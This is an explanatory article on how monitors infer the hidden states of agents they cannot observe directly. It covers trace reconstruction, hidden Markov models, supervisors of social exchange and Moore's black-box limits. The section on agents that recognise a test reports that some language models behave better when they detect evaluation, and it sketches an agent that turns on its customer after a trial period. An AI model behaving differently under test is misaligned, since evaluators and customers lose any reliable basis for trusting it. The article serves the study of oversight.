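In the second step, a camera shows R3 leaving office A. R3 must therefore have moved from E to A during the first step, and since R1 was in A when that step began, R3 broke the norm. No camera has seen R2, but the only corridors out of D lead to A and E, and robots occupied both, so R2 broke the norm whichever way it went. The monitor can report R2's violation without knowing which action caused it.

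Criado and Such give two algorithms for this reasoning. The full version finds every combination of unseen moves that fits what the monitor knows about the situation before and after the step. It infers that a robot made a move only if that move appears in every combination. The number of combinations grows exponentially, so this version is practical only for small systems. The approximate version considers each unseen robot separately and infers a move when the robot had no other option. It also reports a violation when all of the robot's options were forbidden.

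In simulated buildings with up to 500 offices and 250 robots, an ordinary monitor with cameras on 40% of the corridors detected 31% of the violations. The approximate version identified the forbidden move in 40% of cases, and in another 12% it established that a violation had occurred but not which move it was. In buildings small enough for the full search, with cameras on the same share of corridors, the full search and the approximate version did about equally well, each detecting roughly twice the ordinary monitor's 32%. The full search had a clearer advantage in simulations with several norms and with actions that depended on one another. When the monitor had a 40% chance of seeing each action in these simulations, the full search detected 56% of violations, the approximate version 45% and the ordinary monitor 32%.

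The benefit of reconstruction depended heavily on how much choice the robots had. In the large buildings with the fewest corridors, reconstruction raised detection from 51% to 98%. When corridors linked every office to every other, the ordinary monitor detected 42%, and reconstruction identified 49% and established another 7%. Elimination works only when an agent has few options, like a robot in a corridor or an ordering agent that can only pay an order, cancel it or leave it open. The pricing agent can write almost anything in a message, so the firm could seldom deduce the wording of a message it had missed.

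### Filling gaps in a trace

If many actions are possible but some are much more likely than others, a monitor can combine a rule with a hidden Markov model. *Runtime Verification with State Estimation* (Stoller, Bartocci and colleagues, 2011) presents this method for programs that would run too slowly if the monitor recorded every event. The monitor switches off from time to time, which leaves gaps in the trace, and it calculates the probability that the complete run, including the gaps, satisfied the rule.

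The method tracks the program's hidden state together with the current state of the rule's automaton. When the monitor records an event, the automaton moves in the usual way and the forward algorithm updates the probabilities of the hidden states. At a gap, the monitor has no record of which event occurred, so it computes the result of every possible event. Each one moves the automaton to some next state, and the monitor weights that move by the event's probability in the hidden Markov model. If the length of the gap is also unknown, the monitor averages over the possible lengths.

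Stoller and colleagues illustrate the method with a Mars rover. A ground station sends a command, the rover dispatches it to an instrument, and the instrument reports success or failure. The rule requires every command to succeed eventually, with no failure reported before the success. In their example model, a result follows a dispatch with probability 0.93, and the result is a success with probability 0.97.

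Suppose the trace shows a command and a dispatch and then ends in a gap that hides exactly one event. Under the model, the probability that the missing event was a success is 0.93 × 0.97, or about 0.90. A monitor that ignored the gap would find a command with no success and conclude that the rover had broken the rule.

Stoller and colleagues tested the method on 200 traces of 200 commands each, which they generated by simulating the rover in software, and made about half of the traces violate the rule. They chose the model's six hidden states and its structure by hand, learned its probabilities from half of the traces and used the other half for evaluation. A simulated monitor then hid 47% of the events. They grouped the test traces by estimated probability of compliance and compared each group's average estimate with the share that actually complied. The average difference was 0.0205, against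 0.3135 for a monitor that ignored the gaps.

This shows that the probabilities were well calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the traces given a 70% chance of compliance did comply. It doesn't show how well the method distinguished compliant traces from non-compliant ones. A monitor that gave every trace the overall compliance rate would also be well calibrated, but it couldn't be used to tell which traces were more likely to comply.

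The problem was also easier in the test than it would be in practice. The monitor was told where every gap was and that each hid one event. It was also told which command each missing event belonged to, which the experimenters had looked up in the complete trace. They acknowledge that this is generally unrealistic and leave the harder case to later work. Export rules kept them from using traces of the actual rover software.

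The estimates can also help a monitor decide what to watch. On a project page also titled *Runtime Verification with State Estimation*, Bartocci, Grosu and colleagues describe a follow-up that predicts how likely each monitored item is to violate the rule soon, and uses these predictions to switch recording on and off. If the pump firm couldn't check every message, it could similarly record in full the orders that seem most likely to go wrong.

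In *Watchdogs and Oracles* (2025), Ferrando suggests that a language model could propose plausible events to fill the gaps, since it may recognise patterns that a small hand-built model would miss. The monitor would discard proposals it couldn't verify and return to ordinary checking. He presents this as a direction for research and reports no experiment.

### When the model is wrong

All these methods start from a list of possibilities that someone chose in advance. For Criado and Such, the list is the map of the building and the moves a robot can make. If the map left out a corridor from D to the empty office C, R2 might have gone there legally, and the monitor would wrongly report a violation. Stoller and colleagues chose their six states by hand. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues used the data to determine the number of states, but still assumed that a small set of states was the right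 kind of description.

The firm's list of possible states may be incomplete. Suppose the pricing agent is working as the supplier intends and has raised its prices because the firm seems to be in a hurry. The model has no state for this, and its probabilities must add up to 1, so after two mismatches the monitor puts the probability of a fault at 0.79. Adding a "bargaining hard" state helps only if that state produces different observations from a fault. If a hard bargainer also mismatches 60% of the time, counting mismatches can't distinguish the two explanations. Recording the direction of each mismatch could, since a hard bargainer would rarely quote below the list price, while a broken agent might do so often.

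The methods also assume the model stays valid while the monitor uses it. Criado and Such assume a given action always has the same effect and that only the agents' actions change the situation. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues keep the transition probabilities constant throughout a conversation, but note that the model would need changing probabilities if the dynamics shifted, for example as the context grew. A supplier can also replace the language model behind its agent overnight without telling its customers.

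Even a change outside the agent can make the model wrong. Suppose the supplier publishes new prices but the firm keeps using the old list, so that a sound agent now mismatches 30% of the time instead of 10%. After two mismatches, the correct probability of a fault is 0.34, but the monitor uses the old rate and reports 0.79. If the firm is unsure of a rate, it can enter a range instead of a single number, as Dimuro and colleagues did in their 2008 model, but the range has to include the true value.

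The firm can catch some of these errors by comparing the model's predictions with what happens. The original model predicts mismatches in about 27% of replies in the long run. With the outdated list, the rate would rise to 40%, and a few hundred quotes would be enough to show that something was wrong, but not necessarily what. A 40% rate would also fit an agent that was faulty 60% of the time with an up-to-date list, and in general quite different models can account for the same behaviour. In this case the firm can find out which explanation is right by downloading the current price list.

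## How can one supervisor handle both kinds of agent?

The pump firm can read its ordering agent's records, so when that agent deals with the supplier's pricing agent, the firm has to estimate only the pricing agent's state. Between 2006 and 2008, Dimuro and colleagues designed a supervisor for such mixed systems. It calculates the state of transparent agents from their records and estimates the state of non-transparent ones from their reports. It then uses both results in a single procedure to recommend what the agents should do next.

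The supervisor's purpose is to keep the agents' dealings in balance. *Systems of exchange values as tools for multi-agent organizations* introduced this idea and linked the balance to whether agents keep dealing with one another.

### Exchange values

The agents in this model judge each service they perform for each other by its exchange values. Suppose the pricing agent moves the firm's order to the front of the queue as a favour. The pricing agent has made an investment, which always counts as negative, and gains a credit. The ordering agent has received a satisfaction and incurs a debt. Later the pricing agent may call in the credit, perhaps by asking the firm to accept its next delivery in two loads. The ordering agent then makes the investment and the pricing agent receives the satisfaction.

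Dimuro and colleagues call investments and satisfactions material values, and they call credits and debts virtual values. An agent's material result is the sum of its investments and satisfactions so far. Its virtual result is the sum of its credits and debts.

People judge everyday favours as good or bad, seldom as exact amounts, and the model imitates this by representing each value as an interval. Two intervals count as equivalent if their midpoints are approximately equal. With invented figures, the two favours look like this:

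| Service | Pricing agent | Ordering agent |
|---|---|---|
| Order moved to the front of the queue | Investment of [−5, −3] | Satisfaction of [4, 6] |
| Delivery accepted in two loads | Satisfaction of [3, 5] | Investment of [−6, −4] |
| Material result after both | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] |

After the first favour, the pricing agent had given more than it had received, so its material result was unfavourable and the ordering agent's was favourable. After the second, both intervals contained zero and the agents were in equilibrium. The supervisor can also aim for a point other than zero, since a trading relationship may leave both sides better off.

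The model assumes that dealings within one pair of agents don't affect any other pair. This simplifies the calculation but is doubtful for a supplier, because moving one customer's order forward usually moves another's back.

### Two routes to the material result

For a transparent agent, the supervisor reads the investments and satisfactions and adds them up. It does the same with the credits and debts.

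The supervisor can't read any of these values in a non-transparent agent. Instead, one module records what the agent reports about its virtual result, which can be a debt, a credit or neither (a null result). A hidden Markov model uses these reports to produce a plausible material result. The reports are evidence because an agent that has received more than it gave should have a debt, and one that has given more should have a credit.

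How good the evidence is depends on the agent's habits of reporting. The 2008 model describes three such habits. The table shows the most probable report in each case:

| Actual material result | Realistic agent | Over-evaluator | Under-evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | Debt | Credit | Debt |
| Equilibrium | Null | Credit | Debt |
| Unfavourable | Credit | Credit | Debt |

The supervisor can infer a realistic agent's state from its report with near certainty. An over-evaluator most probably reports a credit in every state, so the supervisor learns little from a credit. It learns more from a null report, which in the model is much more likely when the agent's result is favourable than when it is unfavourable. To use this, the supervisor has to know that the agent is an over-evaluator.

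### From results to recommendations

Once the supervisor has a material result for each agent, it treats the results the same way, whichever route produced them. Its decision procedure is a Markov decision process, a model that lists the possible states, the available actions, the probability of each next state after an action, and a reward for each action in each state. Solving it gives a policy, which specifies the best action in every state.

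Dimuro, Costa and colleagues work out this procedure for transparent agents in *Centralized Regulation of Social Exchanges Between Personality-Based Agents*. A state is a pair of classes, one for each agent's material result, and the target is the state in which both agents are in equilibrium. An action can compensate an agent for its whole surplus or shortfall, or move the agent's result up or down by some number of steps.

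One rule limits the actions. Two agents can't both gain from the same exchange, because one must perform a service and loses value by doing so. If the pricing agent is behind and the ordering agent is ahead, the ordering agent can perform a service that brings both to equilibrium. The paper's sample reward function assigns this action a reward of 30. If both agents are behind, the same action receives −30, because compensating both would break the rule.

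The supervisor then has to take a longer path, as follows:

1. The pricing agent performs a service that costs it little and puts the ordering agent slightly ahead.
2. The ordering agent returns a service. It is now in equilibrium, and the pricing agent is only slightly behind.
3. The ordering agent performs another small service, which leaves it slightly behind and the pricing agent slightly ahead.
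4. The pricing agent returns this service, and both are in equilibrium.

Dimuro and colleagues prove that four steps are enough from any starting state if both agents follow every recommendation and each class on the supervisor's scale is wider than the tolerance around the target, but at most three times as wide.

The supervisor uses the virtual results to decide how to bring about a service. If the pricing agent has a credit, the supervisor recommends that it call in the credit. If not, the ordering agent would have to offer the service spontaneously. The recommendation specifies only what the exchange should be worth to each agent, so someone still has to find a service that matches those values.

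### Agents that ignore the supervisor

The supervisor can recommend an exchange but can't force one. Some agents in the model always follow its recommendations, some never do, and some do with a set probability. When agents don't follow a recommendation, they act on their personality traits. An egoist mostly accepts exchanges that improve its own result, and an altruist mostly accepts those that benefit its partner. A fanatic very probably moves to equilibrium and avoids anything else. A tolerant agent usually moves to equilibrium but accepts other outcomes.

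If agents obey with probability h, the probability of moving from one state to another is:

h × (probability under the recommendation) + (1 − h) × (probability under the agents' own traits)

For example, two tolerant agents in equilibrium stay there with probability 0.639 if they ignore the supervisor. If they obey it half the time, the probability rises to 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.639, or about 0.82.

Two egoists that ignore the supervisor get stuck once both are behind. They refuse to exchange forever, because any further service would leave one of them worse off. If they obey the supervisor half the time, they have a 50% chance of leaving that state at each step.

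The group also simulated 1,000 rounds of dealings between an egoist politician and an altruist voter. The voter contributed votes, and the politician contributed decisions that favoured the voter. The supervisor aimed for a material result of 1,000 for each, and a single exchange could change a result by up to 100.

| Share of elections in which the agents obeyed | Range of material results |
|---|---|
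| 0% | −3,000 to 2,400 |
| 2% | −850 to 1,800 |
| 25% | 500 to 1,500 |
| 100% | 900 to 1,100 |

Obeying in only 2% of elections halved the range and kept the politician from profiting steadily at the voter's expense, but the results were still off target almost all the time. With full obedience, the results were never further from the target than one exchange could move them.

Both agents were transparent in this simulation, so the supervisor always knew the true results. The simulation shows that the recommendations work when the supervisor's inputs are correct. If the supervisor mistook the pricing agent's shortfall for a surplus, it would recommend that the agent give even more, and an obedient agent would do so.

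### The interval-valued hidden Markov model

The estimates for non-transparent agents come from a hidden Markov model in which each starting, transition and observation probability has its own range. Dimuro and colleagues define the model for a pair of agents. It has nine states, one for each combination of the two agents' material results (favourable, equilibrium or unfavourable), and nine observations, one for each combination of their reports (debt, null or credit).

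The model uses ranges because specialists disagree about the right figures for a given personality. In one of its tables, two tolerant agents in equilibrium stay there with a probability between 62.5% and 65.2%, which is a narrow range for a quantity that nobody has measured. If specialists disagree more widely than that, the results are more uncertain than the model's ranges indicate.

Even moderate ranges can have a large effect on the estimate. With exact mismatch rates, one mismatch raised the pump firm's estimated probability of a fault from 0.10 to 0.40. If the firm instead enters ranges of 0.5 to 0.7 for a faulty agent and 0.05 to 0.15 for a sound one, the same mismatch can raise the estimate to anywhere from 0.27 to 0.61.

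The calculation can also widen a range more than it should, because the faulty agent's mismatch rate appears in both the top and the bottom of the fraction. Ordinary interval arithmetic computes each part separately, as if the rate could be 0.7 in one and 0.5 in the other, and returns a range of 0.24 to 0.74. Over many observations, the extra width can build up until the range is useless.

*Probabilidades Intervalares em Modelos Ocultos de Markov* (2006) provides interval versions of the forward, backward, Viterbi and Baum-Welch algorithms, which the supervisor applies to the agents' reports.

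The supervisor then gives the decision procedure only the most probable current state, discarding the uncertainty it has calculated. If the pricing agent is behind with probability 0.51, the supervisor makes the same recommendation as if it had read the shortfall in the agent's records. An operator might prefer a supervisor that waits for more evidence when the estimate is this close.

### Estimating states from reports

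To test the estimates, Dimuro and colleagues took pairs of agents with every combination of traits. For each pair, they calculated the probability of every possible sequence of two consecutive observations and the pair of states that most probably produced each sequence.

When both agents were tolerant and realistic, the estimated states generally followed their reports. For example, when both reported debts and then null results, the most probable explanation was that both had been ahead and had moved to equilibrium.

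The supervisor did not follow the agents' reports when they implied an impossible exchange. In one sequence, the first agent reported a null result and the second a credit, and then both reported null results. Taken literally, these reports mean that the second agent recovered its shortfall without the first giving anything up, which the rules of exchange forbid. The model inferred that both agents had probably been in equilibrium all along and that the reported credit was wrong. This sequence was also less probable than the others ending in null results.

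The estimates were less closely tied to the reports when one agent was an under-evaluator and the other an over-evaluator. Almost 70% of the observations ending in null results coincided with transitions to equilibrium. This is a weaker result than an accuracy of 70%, for two reasons.

One reason is that the comparison, as the paper describes it, is between the reports and the states the model itself finds most probable, with no independent record of the agents' true states. The figure therefore measures how often the model takes null reports at face value, not how often the model is right.

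The figure also seems to count every sequence equally, although some are far more common than others. The paper lists three sequences that end in null results for this pair:

| Reports | Probability of the sequence | Most probable final state |
|---|---|---|
| Null and null, then null and null | 0.074% to 0.096% | Both in equilibrium |
| Debt and credit, then null and null | 1.745% to 2.084% | One behind, the other in equilibrium |
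| Credit and debt, then null and null | At most 0.0017% | Both in equilibrium |

Two of the three sequences lead to equilibrium, but the third, which doesn't, is about twenty times as probable as the other two together. A supervisor that saw one of these sequences would therefore nearly always see the third, in which the null reports were misleading.

The most common sequence for this pair was a debt and a credit reported twice in a row, with a probability of 33% to 37%. The under-evaluator tends to report a debt and the over-evaluator a credit even when they are in equilibrium, so most of the reports the supervisor would receive from them reflect their reporting habits more than their balances.

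### Recognising a new agent's traits

The supervisor needs a model of an agent's traits before it can interpret the agent's reports. When an unfamiliar agent joins the system, the supervisor only observes at first. It adjusts a hidden Markov model to the agent's most frequent reports and compares the adjusted model with a library of models for known traits. It starts making recommendations only after this comparison.

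The supervisor compares models by measuring the distance between them. For two ranges [x₁, x₂] and [y₁, y₂], the distance is the larger of |x₁ − y₁| and |x₂ − y₂|. The distance between two tables of probabilities is the largest distance between corresponding entries. If every model in the library is more than 0.7 away, the supervisor records a new trait. Otherwise, it assigns the agent to the closest model.

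Dimuro and colleagues tested this with five non-transparent agents that dealt with transparent ones. In the reports below, D is a debt, N a null result and C a credit:

| Sequence of reports | Frequency of the sequence | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| (D, D), (N, N), (N, N) | 75–85% | Tolerance |
| (D, D), (N, N), (N, N) | 95–100% | New trait |
| (D, N), (D, D), (D, D) | 55–65% | Egoism |
| (N, N), (C, C), (C, C) | 35–45% | Altruism |
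| (D, C), (C, N), (D, C), (C, N) | 45–55% | New trait |

The egoism and altruism results make sense because agents that keep reporting debts have probably received more than they gave, and agents that keep reporting credits have given more than they received.

The two results for the same sequence are harder to interpret. The supervisor classified an agent that returned to equilibrium about 80% of the time as tolerant, but assigned a new trait to one that nearly always did so. In the model, a fanatic is an agent that very probably moves to equilibrium, so fanaticism would seem to fit the second agent. Dimuro and colleagues don't explain why the supervisor chose a new trait instead. The results do show that the classification depends on how often a sequence occurs as well as on what the agents report. A supervisor that had seen only a few exchanges could easily confuse a rate of 80% with one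 of 95%.

The threshold of 0.7 is also very loose. Probabilities run from 0 to 1, so no distance can exceed 1. Two models could differ by 65 percentage points in an important probability and still count as the same trait. The group chose 0.7 because, in its simulations, models further apart than that no longer behaved as expected. Other traits might need a different threshold.

Each adjusted model also rests on little evidence. With nine states and nine observations, a model has 9 starting probabilities, 81 transition probabilities and 81 observation probabilities, although the rules of exchange exclude some of the transitions. The supervisor adjusts all of these to fit the frequency of a sequence of three or four observations. Many different models could fit such a sequence equally well, so the outcome may depend heavily on which model the supervisor starts from.

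For simplicity, the test included only realistic agents, so it left out what is probably the hardest case, telling a truthful altruist from an over-evaluator. Both keep reporting credits, the altruist because it gives more than it receives and the over-evaluator regardless of what it has given. The supervisor could mistake one for the other from the reports alone, and a supplier that wanted more favours from the pump firm would have a reason to exploit this.

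Dimuro and colleagues also treat finding out how obedient an agent is as trivial, but an agent may do what the supervisor recommends for reasons other than obedience. Two tolerant agents in equilibrium stay there 64% of the time without supervision, so a supervisor that recommended staying would see them comply in most rounds and learn little about their obedience. To learn more, it would have to recommend something they would rarely do on their own.

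The results from 2007 and 2008 cover the two halves of the design separately. In the published tests, the politician and the voter received recommendations but were transparent, while the non-transparent agents gave reports but received no recommendations. It is not yet known how far errors in the estimates would disturb the balance the supervisor is meant to maintain. All the agents were simulated, with traits the designers had defined, so the tests provide no evidence about agents that other organisations have built for their own purposes.

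### Agents that regulate their own exchanges

In later work, the group moved the supervisor inside the agents. In *Uma arquitetura de Agentes BDI para auto-regulação de Trocas Sociais*, Gonçalves, Dimuro and Costa describe an agent that reads its own material result and estimates its partner's. Each agent therefore faces a small version of the mixed problem, because it is transparent to itself but its partner is not.

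The agent no longer relies on what its partner reports about debts and credits. Instead, it offers or requests a service and observes whether the partner accepts. An altruist is likely to accept requests and refuse offers, and an egoist is likely to do the opposite. A tolerant agent is equally likely to accept either.

Refusals are probably better evidence than reports. An agent can claim a credit without giving anything up, but an egoist that wanted to pass as an altruist would have to perform services and turn down offers. It could still do this for a while if it expected a larger gain later. Some information is lost because two possible answers replace the three kinds of report, so the agent may need more exchanges to reach a conclusion.

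Gonçalves and colleagues also change the decision procedure to a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent cannot see its partner's state and uses its observations to choose actions. To keep the calculation manageable, they divide the problem into three smaller ones, for cases where the agent's own result is favourable, unfavourable or in equilibrium.

When an agent's balance starts to drift, it checks how often its partner has refused. If the pattern matches a known trait, the agent takes a set of ready-made plans from its library. If not, it learns a hidden Markov model of the partner, converts this into a new decision process and derives new plans. The agent puts its own balance second until it has identified the partner, so its balance can suffer while it learns.

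The implementation was still in development when the paper appeared. It mentions good results from some early experiments but gives no figures.

Converting between the two models can be difficult because the state in an ordinary hidden Markov model changes by itself, while the probability of each change in the decision process depends on what the agent does. A model of how a partner usually behaves therefore has to be turned into a model of how the partner responds to an offer and to a request.

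*Regulating social exchanges in open MAS* (Pereira Dimuro and da Rocha Costa, 2015) proves theorems for converting each kind of model into the other. It also describes the problem more generally, as one agent trying to induce another to interact in a way that leads both to a target state. The proofs rely on the structure the models have in social exchanges, so they don't show how to convert models of arbitrary agents.

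### How a transparent partner improves the estimate

In the 2008 test, the five non-transparent agents dealt with transparent partners. The test had no comparison with non-transparent partners, so it doesn't show how much the transparent ones helped. Some of the benefit follows from the model itself. If the supervisor can read one agent's material result, it knows half of each state, so only three of the nine states remain possible.

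The supervisor can also use the transparent partner's records to check reports. If the pricing agent claims a credit, the ordering agent's log should include a service that the pricing agent performed, and if it doesn't, the claim is false. Even when the service is there, the supervisor can't tell from the log how large the credit should be, because each agent judges the value of a service for itself.

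The same reasoning applies to faults. So far, the firm has treated every mismatch between a quote and the price list as evidence about the pricing agent. But the ordering agent could also cause one, for example by requesting the wrong grade of valve. Suppose a mismatch has probability 0.6 if either agent is at fault, or both, and 0.1 if neither is. Before the quote, the probability of a fault is 0.1 for the pricing agent and 0.2 for the ordering agent, and the two are independent. The firm then sees a mismatch:

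| Pricing agent | Ordering agent | Probability before the quote | Probability of a mismatch | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | Faulty | 0.02 | 0.6 | 0.012 |
| Faulty | Sound | 0.08 | 0.6 | 0.048 |
| Sound | Faulty | 0.18 | 0.6 | 0.108 |
| Sound | Sound | 0.72 | 0.1 | 0.072 |

The products add up to 0.24, and the two rows with a faulty pricing agent account for 0.06 of this. Without looking at the log, the firm should therefore put the probability that the pricing agent is faulty at 0.06 / 0.24 = 0.25.

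Suppose the firm now reads its ordering agent's log and finds that the agent was sound. Only the second and fourth rows remain, and the probability that the pricing agent is faulty rises to 0.048 / 0.12 = 0.40. If the firm instead finds that the ordering agent was at fault, only the first and third rows remain, and the probability falls to 0.012 / 0.12 = 0.10, the same as before the quote. A fault in the ordering agent makes a mismatch equally likely whether or not the pricing agent is faulty, so the mismatch is no longer evidence against the supplier.

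The log becomes more valuable as mismatches accumulate. Suppose that any fault persists from one quote to the next and that mismatches are otherwise independent. After two mismatches, the probability that the pricing agent is faulty is 0.33 without the log and 0.80 with a log that shows the ordering agent was sound. Without the log, further mismatches can't raise the probability above 0.36, because they are stronger evidence that something is wrong but are equally likely whichever agent is responsible.

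If the firm couldn't read the log, it could send the same ordering agent to other suppliers. If mismatches occurred there too, the ordering agent would probably be the cause. This takes more time, and it works only if the other suppliers' agents are reliable.

The log adds little when the ordering agent is already very unlikely to be at fault. If the ordering agent's initial probability of fault were 0.01 instead of 0.2, the pricing agent's probability of fault after one mismatch would be 0.39 without the log and 0.40 with a log that showed no fault.

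The firm also has to allow for faults that its log check misses. Suppose the check misses one in five of the ordering agent's faults and never raises a false alarm. After one mismatch, a clean result then raises the probability that the pricing agent has a fault to 0.35, rather than the 0.40 it would be if the check caught every fault.

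## What can behaviour never settle about an agent's internal state?

The ordering agent's log helped the pump firm because it could rule out an explanation that the quotes alone left open. The firm has no such log for the pricing agent, and some questions about that agent will stay open no matter how many quotes it collects.

Edward Moore proved the classic results on this subject in "Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines" (1956). In his thought experiments, an experimenter can feed inputs to a sealed machine and read its outputs but can't open it. The machine has a finite number of states. Its current state determines its output, and its current state and next input together determine its next state.

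### The next output can be a surprise

Moore showed that no finite experiment can identify a machine about which the experimenter knows nothing in advance. *Building the Observer into the System* (2014) summarises the proof. Given a record of every transition the machine has made so far, one can always construct a machine with more states that reproduces the whole record and then does something different. The number of such machines is unlimited, so the record never determines what the observed machine will do next.

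Suppose the firm is choosing between two suppliers' agents. The simple agent honours every quote. The counting agent honours its quotes for the first 1,000 orders, then adds 5% to the agreed price of every later order. After 1,000 orders with each, the firm has two identical records. The counting agent is plausible, since a supplier might offer new customers fixed terms for their first 1,000 orders, and counting to 1,000 takes only ten bits of memory.

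Both agents were certain to produce this record of 1,000 clean orders, so it isn't evidence for one over the other. If the firm initially thought the simple agent was nine times as likely as the other, it should still think so.

The firm could appeal to simplicity, but how much this favours the simple agent depends on whether one counts states or lines of code. The simple agent needs one state and the counting agent needs 1,001, yet their programs might differ by a single line. In *Building the Observer into the System*, the assumption that a black box will only do what it has already done is a hypothesis that the next observation may refute.

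### States that one experiment can't separate

Moore's other main result holds even if the experimenter has the machine's complete design. *Empirical logic of finite automata* describes this setting as a black box with a known description but an unknown initial state. Calude and Calude (2002), in *Automata*, reproduce Moore's example, a machine with four states and two possible inputs. Here it is as a very simple pricing agent:

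| Current state | Price shown | Next state after a small order | Next state after a large order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Standard | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | Standard | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | Standard | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | Surcharge | 2 | 2 |

Any two of these states behave differently. State 4 shows a surcharge at once. A small order leads to a standard price from state 2 but to a surcharge from states 1 and 3. A large order separates state 1 from state 3.

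Suppose the agent shows the standard price and the firm wants to know which state it is in. If the firm begins with a small order, states 1 and 3 both lead to state 4, so no later order can reveal which of the two the agent started in. If the firm begins with a large order, it can no longer distinguish state 1 from state 2. The firm therefore can never rule out every other starting state when the agent starts in state 1.

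After one small order, the firm knows the agent's current state but has lost information about its earlier state. A surcharge means that the agent is now in state 4, and a standard price means that it is now in state 1. This is enough for a monitor that only has to predict the agent's next move, but not for someone investigating what state the agent was in at 15:41.

Calude and Calude compare the result to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, since the measurement that answers one question makes another unanswerable. They also point out that the comparison fails in one respect, because the machine was in a definite state all along, which anyone could have seen by opening it.

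Two copies of the agent in the same state would avoid the problem, because the firm could send a small order to one and a large order to the other. The firm can do this with the ordering agent by restoring it from a saved copy. For the pricing agent, the firm could open two customer accounts, but these act as two copies only if the agent keeps a separate memory for each customer and both memories start out the same. Asking a single agent more questions doesn't help, because each question may change the state the firm is trying to learn.

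### Limiting the number of states

One reply to the first of these results is that if the firm knows a machine has at most n states, it also knows that any two states that differ in behaviour will do so on some sequence of at most n − 1 inputs.

We can sort the states into groups by how they respond to sequences of one input, then two, then three, and so on. Once adding an input splits no group, longer sequences won't either, so the sorting is finished. Until then, each step splits at least one group. The sorting starts with one group and can't end with more groups than there are states, so with n states it takes at most n − 1 steps.

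The two suppliers' agents show that the limit can be reached exactly. Treated as one machine, they have 1 + 1,001 = 1,002 states, so the firm needs at most 1,001 orders to tell them apart. They first differ at order 1,001.

But this only shows that a revealing sequence of inputs exists, and the firm still has to find it. That is easy with the counting agent, which accepts only one kind of input, so the firm just keeps ordering. Most agents accept many kinds of message, and the revealing sequence could be any combination of them.

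Engineers face the same problem when they test whether a finished device matches its specification. *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022) describes how the usual methods work. They lead the device to each state in the specification, try every possible sequence of e + 1 inputs from there, and then add further inputs to identify where the device has ended up. Here e is the number of extra states, meaning how many more states the device might have than the specification says. For a specification with four states and 20 kinds of message, the number of sequences to try grows as follows, before the identifying inputs:

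| Extra states | Sequences |
|---|---|
| 0 | 80 |
| 1 | 1,600 |
| 3 | 640,000 |
| 5 | 256,000,000 |

The number of extra states comes from the tester's assumptions about the device, and the same paper calls this number a measure of uncertainty about the black box.

For a modern agent, a safe upper limit on the number of internal states would be too large to be useful. One kilobyte of memory can be in 2⁸¹⁹² different states, a number with 2,467 digits, and a language-model agent may keep far more than a kilobyte of notes and past messages. Many of these states presumably produce the same behaviour, so the number that matters is smaller, but the firm can't tell from outside how much smaller. Moore's results also concern deterministic machines, while language-model agents usually make some choices at random.

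Programs that learn a machine from its traces have the same difficulty. *Learning Moore Machines from Input-Output Traces* (2016) presents an algorithm that is guaranteed to return the right machine once the set of traces is rich enough, but nothing in the traces shows whether they are rich enough. For example, given 1,000 clean orders from the counting agent, the simplest machine that fits is the simple agent.

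### Three hundred clean orders

The firm might settle for evidence that the agent rarely fails, without identifying the agent exactly. Suppose 300 orders have gone through without a broken quote. If the agent breaks its quotes with probability p on each order, the probability of 300 clean orders is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which equals 5% when p is 0.0099. The firm can therefore put the failure rate below about 1%, with 95% confidence. To put it below 0.1%, the firm would need about 3,000 clean orders.

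The confidence level describes how often the method would give a misleading result. An agent that failed on exactly 1% of orders would still have about a 4.9% chance of completing 300 in a row without a failure. A 95% confidence level doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the failure rate is below 1%, because that probability also depends on what the firm believed beforehand.

The calculation assumes that each order is an independent test. Suppose the firm places ten orders a day and the supplier's usual fault is a bad price file, which spoils every order on the day it is loaded. The 300 orders then amount to 30 tests, one per day, so the firm can conclude only that fewer than about 9.5% of days are bad.

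The conditions must also stay the same. If the supplier was short of stock for only six of the 300 orders, the firm has six observations of how the agent behaves in a shortage. On that evidence, the failure rate during shortages could be as high as 39%. The firm can vary the conditions on purpose and count the results separately for each, but only for conditions it thinks of and can bring about. It can place orders of unusual sizes or at odd hours, but it cannot easily create a shortage of valves.

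Finally, the agent must stay the same. If the supplier replaces the language model behind it after order 200, only the last 100 orders are evidence about the current agent, and they put its failure rate below about 3%. The counting agent breaks this assumption even if nobody replaces its model. It passes every test of 300 orders and a test of 1,000, but after that it fails on every order.

### Agents that recognise a test

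Since 2025, developers and outside evaluators have reported that some language models can often tell a test from ordinary use, and that some behave better when they recognise a test. The effect varies between models and tests, and it is hard to measure because a model may write in its reasoning that it is probably in a test even when this doesn't change what it does next. A model could pick up such behaviour in training without anyone planning it, if well-behaved answers earned rewards in situations that looked like tests.

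If the pricing agent behaves this way, being tested is another condition that differs between the 300 orders and the rest. Suppose the firm used test orders, and the agent recognised 90% of them and honoured every quote on those. If it failed on 10% of the orders it didn't recognise, the failure rate over the whole test would be only 1%. If it recognised 99% of the test orders, the test would provide almost no evidence about how it handles orders it doesn't recognise.

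More test orders don't help if the agent can recognise them all as tests. The firm could make them more like real orders, with ordinary quantities, a real delivery address and payment on time, but it couldn't be sure it had removed every clue. It could instead monitor its real orders, which are the ones it cares about, but it would then find out about a broken quote only after the fact.

### Different models, identical observations

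The firm's hidden Markov models have a similar problem. Tune, Nguyen and Roughan (2013), in *Hidden Markov Model Identifiability via Tensors*, call two such models equivalent if they give the same probability to every sequence of observations, whatever its length. They note that, for a given model, one can construct an equivalent model with more states. No amount of data can distinguish between equivalent models, even if they describe the agent quite differently.

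Suppose that faults in the pricing agent last for only one reply, so that whether it is faulty now has no bearing on whether it is faulty next time. Here are three models of the agent, with invented figures:

| Model | Probability of a fault at each reply | Mismatch rate if faulty | Mismatch rate if sound | Overall mismatch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare, serious faults | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
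| Frequent, mild faults | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| No faults | 0 | – | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Under all three models, each quote has a 15% chance of not matching the price list, independent of the other quotes, so the firm would expect to see the same pattern of mismatches. But the probability that a mismatch came from a fault is 0.40 under the first model, 0.67 under the second and zero under the third.

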